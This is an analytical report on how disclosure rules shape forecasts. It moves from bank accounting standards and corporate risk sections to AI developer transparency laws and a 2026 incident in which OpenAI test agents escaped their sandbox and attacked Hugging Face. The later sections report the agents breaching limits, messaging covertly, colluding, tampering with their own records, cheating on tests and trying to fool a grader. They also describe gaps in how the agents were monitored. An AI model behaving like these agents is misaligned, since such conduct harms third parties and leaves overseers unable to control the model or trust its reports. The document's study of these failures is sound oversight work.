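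Outsiders may therefore have ended up with forecasts that were slightly less accurate but depended less on a manager's favour. The studies don't measure whether analysts also became more willing to publish bad news.

### What happened when the SEC lost in court

In September 2005 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's case against the software company Siebel Systems. The SEC had argued that an official's remarks in private meetings with investors contrasted with the company's public statements. The rule against selective disclosure stayed the same, but managers had less reason to fear it.

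Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025), in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, found that analysts' forecasts and recommendations moved share prices by 0.09 percentage points a day more in the year after the decision than in the year before. By comparison, companies' own announcements moved prices by 0.76%. Foreign companies that trade in the United States but are exempt from the rule showed no significant increase, so a general change in the market probably doesn't explain the result. The increase was larger when an analyst's report mentioned a recent meeting with managers.

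They estimate that private disclosure returned to roughly its level before the rule, stayed there for about four years, and faded after the SEC brought a new case in 2009. This evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the meetings knows what managers said. But securities lawyers the researchers surveyed agreed that managers had worried less about liability after the decision.

Enforcement made international accounting standards more useful to analysts. Strict enforcement of Regulation Fair Disclosure, however, reduces what managers tell analysts, so it may make forecasts less accurate even while the rule does what the SEC intended.

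### When banks have to publish a forecast

In 2016 the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued the Current Expected Credit Loss standard (CECL), which replaced the rule that had helped keep banks' loan-loss allowances low in 2008. When a bank makes a loan, it must now estimate how much it expects to lose over the loan's whole life. Larger listed banks were due to start in 2020 and smaller ones in 2023.

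Analysts forecast the provision, which is the amount a bank deducts from its profit each quarter for loan losses:

provision = new allowance − old allowance + loans written off

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans and writes off $20 million of them every quarter. It expects to lose 2% of its loans over their lifetime if unemployment stays at 4%, and 3% if unemployment rises to 6%. When its economists switch from the first forecast to the second, the allowance rises from $200 million to $300 million, and the provision is $120 million. If they switch back a quarter later, the provision is minus $80 million, even though borrowers have behaved the same way throughout.

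An analyst now has to predict the bank's own forecast. If she thinks the bank will assume 5% unemployment and set an allowance of $250 million, she will forecast a provision of $70 million in the first quarter and be wrong by $50 million, however well she understands the loans. Banks may also choose their own method for estimating losses, so two banks with identical loans can report different provisions.

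*Current Expected Credit Loss (CECL) Model and Analyst Forecasts* (Bonsall, Schmidt and Xie, 2022) compares 205 larger banks with 140 smaller banks that did not yet have to adopt the standard, using data from 2018 to 2021. Analysts' errors in forecasting provisions rose by 0.4 standard deviations more at the larger banks, and their disagreement rose by 0.6 standard deviations more.

After the change, the number of analysts forecasting provisions at the larger banks fell by half a standard deviation relative to the smaller banks, although the average at the larger banks stayed at about 5.7. Bonsall and colleagues put the decline at about one analyst per bank, but that figure is doubtful because they calculated it by taking the exponential of a coefficient on a logarithm, which gives a ratio and not a number of analysts.

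The pandemic began in the same quarter as the new standard and could have made large banks harder to forecast on its own. Several checks make it less likely to be the whole explanation. Analysts' forecasts of earnings before provisions, which the standard did not affect, got no worse. Errors rose more at banks where the standard had a larger effect on the accounts, and they remained higher in 2021, after the recession had ended. But Bonsall and colleagues say they can't rule out the pandemic and warn against applying their results to normal years. Chen and Huang (2026) add that American evidence from this period is hard to interpret because the government gave borrowers huge support and Congress let banks delay adoption.

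*Current expected credit loss model adoption*, a 2025 journal article, found the swings expected from the worked example. Banks using the standard set aside more for credit losses than other banks early in the pandemic, then less, or even negative amounts, as the outlook improved.

Banks' own forecasts make the figure even harder to predict. Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts*, obtained confidential forecasts that 22 large banks gave regulators between 2014 and 2022, and applied the same test of revisions and errors that researchers use on analysts. The banks overreacted, so when a bank raised its forecast of loan losses, actual losses tended to come in below the new forecast, especially for forecasts further ahead. Analysts make the same kind of mistake when forecasting long-run growth. This overreaction carried over into the banks'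 provisions, mainly at banks that had adopted the new standard, which relies more on long-range forecasts.

### Do outsiders know less about the loans?

Researchers measure errors in provision forecasts against what a bank reports, not what it eventually loses, so a larger error does not mean that outsiders know less about the bank's loans. Under the old rule, banks could not yet record some losses, and an analyst who included them would miss the reported provision even when right about the loans. *What Do Analysts' Provision Forecasts Tell Us about Expected Credit Loss Recognition?* (Beatty and Liao, 2021) found that analysts' forecasts helped predict future bad loans even after accounting for banks' own provisions.

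The new figures do seem to be more informative about future losses. *Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL) Standard and Banks' Information Production* found that banks that adopted the standard had timelier provisions that better reflected future local economic conditions. These banks also had fewer loan defaults, perhaps because they had invested in better information about borrowers. Bonsall and colleagues report that share prices reacted less to analysts' revised forecasts of provisions after the change. Investors may have trusted the analysts less, or needed them less because the banks now published more.

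*Do Forward-Looking Accounting Standards Improve Bank Analyst Forecasts?* found that a similar international standard, which Chinese banks adopted at different times, made analysts less optimistic and more accurate. The effect was mostly at banks that had previously been slow to admit losses.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Chinese study covers forecasts of total earnings, while the American one covers only provisions. The international standard also requires less foresight, because when a bank first makes a loan, it counts only the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. This shorter horizon should make the bank's estimate easier to predict, although neither study tested this.

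### Risks described in words

Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed companies to include a section on their main risks in their annual reports. Companies selling shares to the public already had to write one, and Anthropic's prospectus includes one. A company doesn't have to say how likely a risk is or how much it might cost. Chiu and colleagues (2017) point out that the SEC gives only broad guidance, so companies have wide freedom in what they write.

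Critics expected companies to respond to mandatory risk factor disclosure by listing every possible risk, and some did. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes a 2009 warning from the gunmaker Remington that bad weather and acts of God might destroy its inventory. Listing everything makes a company harder to sue for omissions, but readers can't tell which risks matter.

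Campbell and colleagues tested whether the sections were really so empty by using a computer to count risk-related words in annual reports from 2005 to 2009 and sort them into types, such as financial, legal and tax. Companies that looked riskier on other measures wrote more about risk, and more about the type of risk they faced. For example, a company with a lot of debt would be expected to write more about financial risk.

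The study also tested whether investors learned anything from the risk disclosures. Most of what a company writes about risk is predictable from its circumstances and earlier reports, so the study looked only at the unexpected part. When a company wrote more than expected, its share price tended to fall around the day of the report and to be more volatile afterwards. After adjustment for the higher risk, the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares narrowed, which suggests that some investors had lost an information advantage over others.

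Changes in the text seem to be the most useful part of risk disclosures. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found lower returns around the filing date for companies that updated their risk sections between annual reports. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* found that comparing individual risks from one report to the next was more informative than counting words. Larger changes were associated with less uncertainty among investors, as measured by option prices.

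Specific wording also helps. An analyst has a better idea what to watch after reading that one factory in Taiwan makes 80% of a company's chips under a contract that ends in March than after reading that problems with suppliers could harm its business. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured specificity by counting the names, places, dates and amounts in each risk section relative to its length. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific sections, and analysts seemed better able to judge the companies' underlying risk. The measure can't distinguish important details from trivial ones, and companies with specific risk sections may also communicate better in other ways.

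None of these results shows that the requirement itself helped, because the studies mainly compare companies that were all subject to it. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) covers risk warnings before and after the SEC made them compulsory. When the warnings were voluntary, companies in greater danger of being sued wrote more of them, updated them more often and used clearer language. These differences largely disappeared under the requirement, which may have made the care a company took over its warnings a weaker signal of its risk. But the differences may have disappeared simply because companies that had written little improved their warnings.

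### What separates these rules from the ones that worked

Requiring companies to report a number is not enough to improve forecasts, since analysts got worse at predicting the one that CECL produces. Most of the successful rules gave outsiders records of what had already happened, such as a division's sales or an unlisted company's accounts. CECL gives them a bank's opinion about the future, which depends on economic assumptions that the bank can change every quarter. The default estimates that European banks published under Basel II were also opinions, but they were associated with better forecasts. This may be because outsiders could compare some of those estimates with the banks' actual loss rates, but no study has tested that explanation.

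Risk sections are even harder to check. If a company warns that it might be sued and nobody sues, the warning wasn't wrong, and it included no probability to compare with the company's record. Analysts can at least verify a company's statement that it depends on one factory.

Companies' discretion over how they report also seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. Forecasts improved when SFAS 131 took away companies' freedom to define their own lines of business, even though it still let them calculate each division's profit in their own way.

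Researchers have not compared two versions of the same rule that differ only in whether companies must give numbers or in how much discretion they have. The risk-section studies also provide much more evidence on share prices than on forecast errors. CECL could be tested better, because smaller American banks had to adopt it in 2023, after the worst of the pandemic. If analysts' errors rose at those banks too, the pandemic would be a much weaker explanation for the earlier results.

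## What must AI developers disclose, and what can they keep back?

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents of the records that made analysts more accurate are its safety test results, the data and computing power behind its models, and the incidents its staff have dealt with. As of December 2026, the public gets most of this information only when a developer chooses to publish it. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to disclose some of it, but much of the most useful information goes only to officials.

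### Measured openness

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers score each developer's disclosures about its main model on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator satisfied. In the latest edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as its training data, computing power and energy use. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

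A developer that publishes nothing on an indicator gets no point, even if the undisclosed answer is harmless. In 2024, for example, several developers revealed that they had used no human labour to create their training data, so their earlier silence on working conditions had hidden nothing embarrassing.

The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one.

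Most of the fall in the average score came from grading different companies. The 2025 edition added four low-scoring newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) and no longer graded some of the strongest performers of 2024. The 13 developers scored 529 points in total, of which the newcomers contributed 86, so the other nine averaged 49. Those nine had averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by about six points, compared with 18 for the full group.

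Even the six points are hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the results, notes that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them stricter. Fewer companies also took part directly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024, but the researchers had to collect their information in 2025. Developers that submit their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they can publish new information in the process.

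Some developers did become more secretive, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only two, so stricter indicators probably don't explain all of the larger drops.

Many of the index's indicators, such as those on energy and labour, have little to do with whether a model could cause a catastrophe. IBM's models are also far less capable than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so IBM has less to hide. The findings on testing are more relevant. Developers publish plenty of test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it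 is.

The 2025 edition, published in December 2025, was still the latest in early December 2026. Its scores therefore predate the first American law on the subject, which took effect in January 2026.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amendments in 2026 made New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, very similar to SB 53. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the EU act.

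| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Much as in California | A summary of training data; Code signatories also publish summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk |
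| What goes only to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Much as in California | Technical documentation on request; signatories' full safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
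| Models used only inside the company | Partly covered | Partly covered | Unclear |

Under California's SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the tests it will run. SFAS 131, the American rule on reporting by division, also let companies calculate profit in their own way, but it required them to report figures. SB 53 prescribes no test or scale, so two developers can both comply without readers being able to tell which has the more dangerous model.

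SB 53 legally binds a developer to its published framework and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR accepted weaker terms in its pilot with four developers, under which the published report did not indicate some of the redactions.

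SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

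Suppose an AI agent escapes from a cybersecurity test, breaks into another company's computers and copies some files. Because nobody is hurt, the developer has to report the escape only if the agent deceived the developer and the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether those conditions are met. A cautious developer may report the escape anyway, but the law gives a secretive one plenty of room not to.

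The public will learn little from the reports that developers do make. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but with the information anonymised and combined. Outsiders may then learn roughly how common reported incidents are, which would help a forecaster, but they still won't know which developer had them.

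SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a grave danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The provision does not include reports to outside evaluators, so it would probably not protect an employee who took such a concern to METR.

New York's deadline of 72 hours is shorter than California's 15 days. Its law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, to oversee AI developers. The office will have colleagues with long experience of examining secretive companies. But Gallemore's study of banks is a reminder that supervisors don't always act on weaknesses they know about.

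### Why European officials see more than European readers

The AI Act itself requires every large developer to publish only one document, a summary of the content used to train the model. Developers must give their technical documentation to the European AI Office when it asks. Those with the riskiest models must also assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

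The Code of Practice replaces that vague phrase with deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The hypothetical escape above would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have five days to report it to the AI Office, though California might never be told about it.

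Signatories also send the AI Office a full report on the risks of each new model. They need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on openness than other developers, although companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

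Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to assess. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. The developer's framework must still cover the dangers of internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of those dangers every three months, or on another schedule it sets. The public does not see these summaries.

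The EU's duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own, excludes models used purely for internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always face the relevant duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so officials can find out about a model while it is still in training. A developer with no plans to sell a model in Europe could argue that none of this applies to it.

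Europe's penalties are much larger than California's. If Anthropic takes in the $52.5 billion that Walravens has forecast for 2026, a 3% European fine would be about $1.6 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be about ten minutes of revenue. A developer that repeatedly broke California's law could owe more, and a lawsuit from the attorney general would be embarrassing, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision. Strict enforcement made international accounting standards more useful to analysts, so there is reason to expect more from the European rules if the Commission uses its powers.

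### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose what would matter to investors. Anthropic (2026) sent a confidential draft of its registration statement to the SEC on 1 June. The public first saw a version on 26 October, so the SEC's staff had almost five months before then to read and question drafts.

Anthropic's published IPO document contains about 69,800 words on risk, compared with 50,400 in the filing of the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Risk factors take up 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

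Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If they misbehave in that work, they could weaken Anthropic's systems or the training of later models. Anthropic also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

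The passages on safety incidents that Nolan and Ortutay quote mostly describe what could happen. Anthropic writes that its models may improve too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place, making incidents more likely, and that a serious incident involving another company's AI could also hurt its business. It states as fact that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and that its own models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned, meaning how reliably they pursue the goals it intends, "may decline as a result".

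That last warning is the most valuable for an outside assessor, because it concerns the evidence behind all of Anthropic's other safety claims. But it includes no number or date, so nobody will be able to check it later. The length of the section is less informative. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, as saying that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. Changes in the text should reveal more, but outsiders can't look for them until Anthropic publishes its next set of risk factors.

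Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic counts only the harms that might cost its shareholders money. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) compares the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he maintains with Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentions excessive reliance on AI once and the loss of human skills not at all. He wants the company to publish a second document on risks to everyone else. Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti finds that its reports describe its efforts more than its results.

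His complaint is really about securities law, which is meant to protect investors and does so here. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to how Anthropic handled the risks it did include. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company mentions extinction only briefly, treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety. Nolan thought the same disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both reactions are understandable, because Nolan was comparing the disclosures with those of other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing them with what Anthropic's own staff say about AI.

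Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research rated Anthropic's shares a buy before the share sale of 19 November, according to Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic's Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO*. Needham started coverage on the first day with a buy rating and a price target of $150. Five days later the shares briefly fell below their offer price, but Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. Chittum (2026), in *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'*, quotes an analyst who called the stock "the clearest public way to own frontier AI".

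These analysts had access to 93 pages of warnings. They may have ignored the warnings, or they may have learned nothing new from them, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish quarterly and annual accounts and promptly announce certain important events. It must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. A dangerous result in an internal safety test would rarely be material unless it delayed a product or frightened customers.

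### What developers volunteer

Developers disclose the most about safety in documents that are more detailed than the law requires. A system card, or model card, accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns these documents into trading cards so that readers can compare the evidence and find the gaps. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the overall danger, taking its models and safeguards together.

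The risk reports are more specific than the prospectus. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the August 2026 report covered a model that Anthropic intended only for internal use and that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. Neither SB 53 nor the prospectus would have required a public assessment of that model. Anthropic also described several of its own mistakes, such as directly training a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and letting agents with access to sensitive resources run without restrictions or monitoring.

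Incidents also appear to change Anthropic's own estimates. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said it raised the rating because it was less certain, though its arguments probably still supported "very low". Outsiders can't easily tell whether the increase was large enough, because the incidents are public but much of the evidence behind the rating is not.

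The reports can also be out of date when they appear. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic chose completeness over speed and described the risks as of that summer, mainly those from Claude Opus 4. By the time it published the report, it had released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers most often withhold details of computing power, training methods and security, along with evidence about how fast their research is going. Sometimes they also withhold the subject of the missing material. In the contents list of one risk report, Anthropic replaced an appendix's title with a redaction notice. Readers can tell that the appendix falls between the pages on protection levels and those on the security of model weights, but not what it covers.

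Developers are not obliged to keep volunteering this much. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's main safety policy, points out that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so readers have to trust its intentions. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and it must publish any material change to that framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. If developers stopped publishing risk reports, the public would be left with the legal minimum, while officials and invited evaluators would lose much less.

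| Information | The public | Officials | Evaluators with private access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of released models | Results the developer selects, plus summaries required by California | Full risk reports for the European AI Office from Code signatories; AISI runs its own tests | Their own tests, often before release |
| Models used only inside the company | What the developer volunteers | Summaries of risk assessments in California; unclear in the EU | Sometimes the models themselves, as in METR's pilot |
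| Safety incidents | What the developer or a victim announces; anonymous yearly summaries from California starting in 2027 | Reports of incidents that meet the legal definition | What staff and documents reveal, within the contract |
| Training data and computing power | A summary of training data in the EU; little about computing power | Technical documentation for the AI Office on request | Some details, which they often can't publish |
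| Redacted parts of risk reports | A description at most | No routine access in California, but developers must keep the full versions of documents required by SB 53 for five years | The full text in some reviews, as when METR reviewed Anthropic's reports |
| Finances and business risks | Accounts and risk factors of listed companies | Drafts of the prospectus, before the public | No more than the public, unless the contract covers them |

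## What did outside assessors know before and after the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet while they took ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published an account of the attack. We can use the two accounts to compare what OpenAI's staff knew on a given date with what outsiders believed.

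### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI says that agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal software system on 12 May, two months before the attack, and that some had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. Around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access, but the agents carried on for another month.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

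The agents' heavy traffic crashed the system late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so they shut it down and rebuilt it without the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

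The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, nobody at OpenAI connected it with the tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate activity inside their own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and reported them to Hugging Face, which had already cancelled some of them while responding to the attack. OpenAI therefore learned about a week after the breach what its agents had done, and told the public on 21 July.

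OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has checked that claim, because the investigators' terms excluded assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

### What outsiders believed before the attack

METR had come close to predicting something like this. In May, it judged that agents inside four developers could plausibly start running on a small scale without permission, which it calls a "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also concluded that agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

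The attack fits most of METR's judgment. Hundreds of agents cooperated without the people in charge knowing, and OpenAI's staff identified the agents' role within about a day of the investigation's start on 19 July. But METR gave no probability or date, so nobody can score the judgment for accuracy.

METR had also collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 incidents the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all the incidents "if applied".

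Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from a document by Google or Meta, which also took part in METR's pilot. These counts largely reflect how much each company published, though ranking the companies by them would put Anthropic last. METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught. METR did its assessment in February and March, and OpenAI's agents started leaving messages a week before the report came out.

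On 26 June, METR (2026) published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length, in hours of human work, of the tasks it completes half the time. METR could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

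METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had detected the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR about it. METR reasoned that OpenAI would therefore probably detect more dangerous tendencies too, and it gave the company credit for extensively monitoring internal use. OpenAI later said that agents had gained administrator access to the internal system on the day METR published this assessment.

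METR was right that such behaviour was easy to see. The agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, so anyone reading it would have had a good chance of noticing. But OpenAI applied this monitoring mainly to its staff's use of coding agents and much less to research work such as the ExploitGym tests. METR's evidence came from incidents OpenAI had caught, so it could not show how many OpenAI was missing in work it wasn't monitoring.

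METR hedged its conclusions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, and METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also warned that a later model that appeared to misbehave less might only be better at avoiding detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports METR's reassurance alongside Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. GPT-5.6 Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without mentioning it.

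OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two days before the breach, gave outside assessors little help. In it, OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "High" and called its launch safeguards "our most robust yet". Those safeguards protected the version that customers use, but the agents in the test ran with fewer of them. About 95% of the attackers ran on a different model, which OpenAI never intended to release and for which outsiders had no system card.

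### How the public account grew

The first public accounts made the attack look smaller and simpler than it was. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described agents that took about 17,600 actions to steal the answers to their test. On 5 August, OpenAI's staff told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been exchanging messages since May. On 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had cleaned up one breakout but missed a second two days later.

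The biggest correction came on 26 August, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until then, people had thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

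Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR staff on the team, wrote afterwards that she had begun with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of the incident, and listed five errors. She had expected only a few agents. She had thought reports that the agents were leaving notes for one another might be garbled, but the team found several channels of communication. She had believed the agents wanted the test's answers. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and that they tampered with the records of their own actions.

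Many people misunderstood why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The columnist who wrote Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* had made the same mistake ever since the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. Their logged reasoning shows that they expected a program to check how they had got the answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's program did not check this, so the attack could not have helped them.

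All five errors made the incident seem less serious than it was. Cotra knew more than most outsiders, since METR had tested one of the models and received private information about incidents at OpenAI. If OpenAI had told METR about the message board, she had evidently not heard about it.

The two reports of 26 August disagree. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main motive was to learn about the scoring program. OpenAI also said that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the outside team found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its sample, in which the record misstated some of what the agent had done.

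Both statements about tampering could be true if OpenAI's monitors read logs other than the transcripts the outside team received. The team could not determine whether this was the case, because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking that report was not part of its terms. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and that its report was less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July.

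### Six days on site

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions on 29 July. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from the final week. They therefore did not examine how the behaviour developed in training, how OpenAI handled its alerts, or the days after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

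The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, and the team substantially revised its report each time. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, it received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. According to Cotra, the team discovered the tampering on its second-to-last day, so a two-day investigation would probably have missed it.

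The team used AI agents to read much of the evidence. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. They made errors that the team took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The team could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis.

OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators said they had noted any other redactions important to their conclusions. But they edited the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, whereas in June METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change its tone. Readers can't judge how much these edits mattered because they can't compare the August report with its earlier draft.

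The investigation also fell short of the standard METR had set in July. The Decoder reported that METR wanted outside researchers to run the models involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. The team interviewed nine researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts, but it did not run the main model or search the training data. As a result, it could describe what the agents did much better than it could explain why. OpenAI studied the training and reported that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the main model, but no outsider has checked this.

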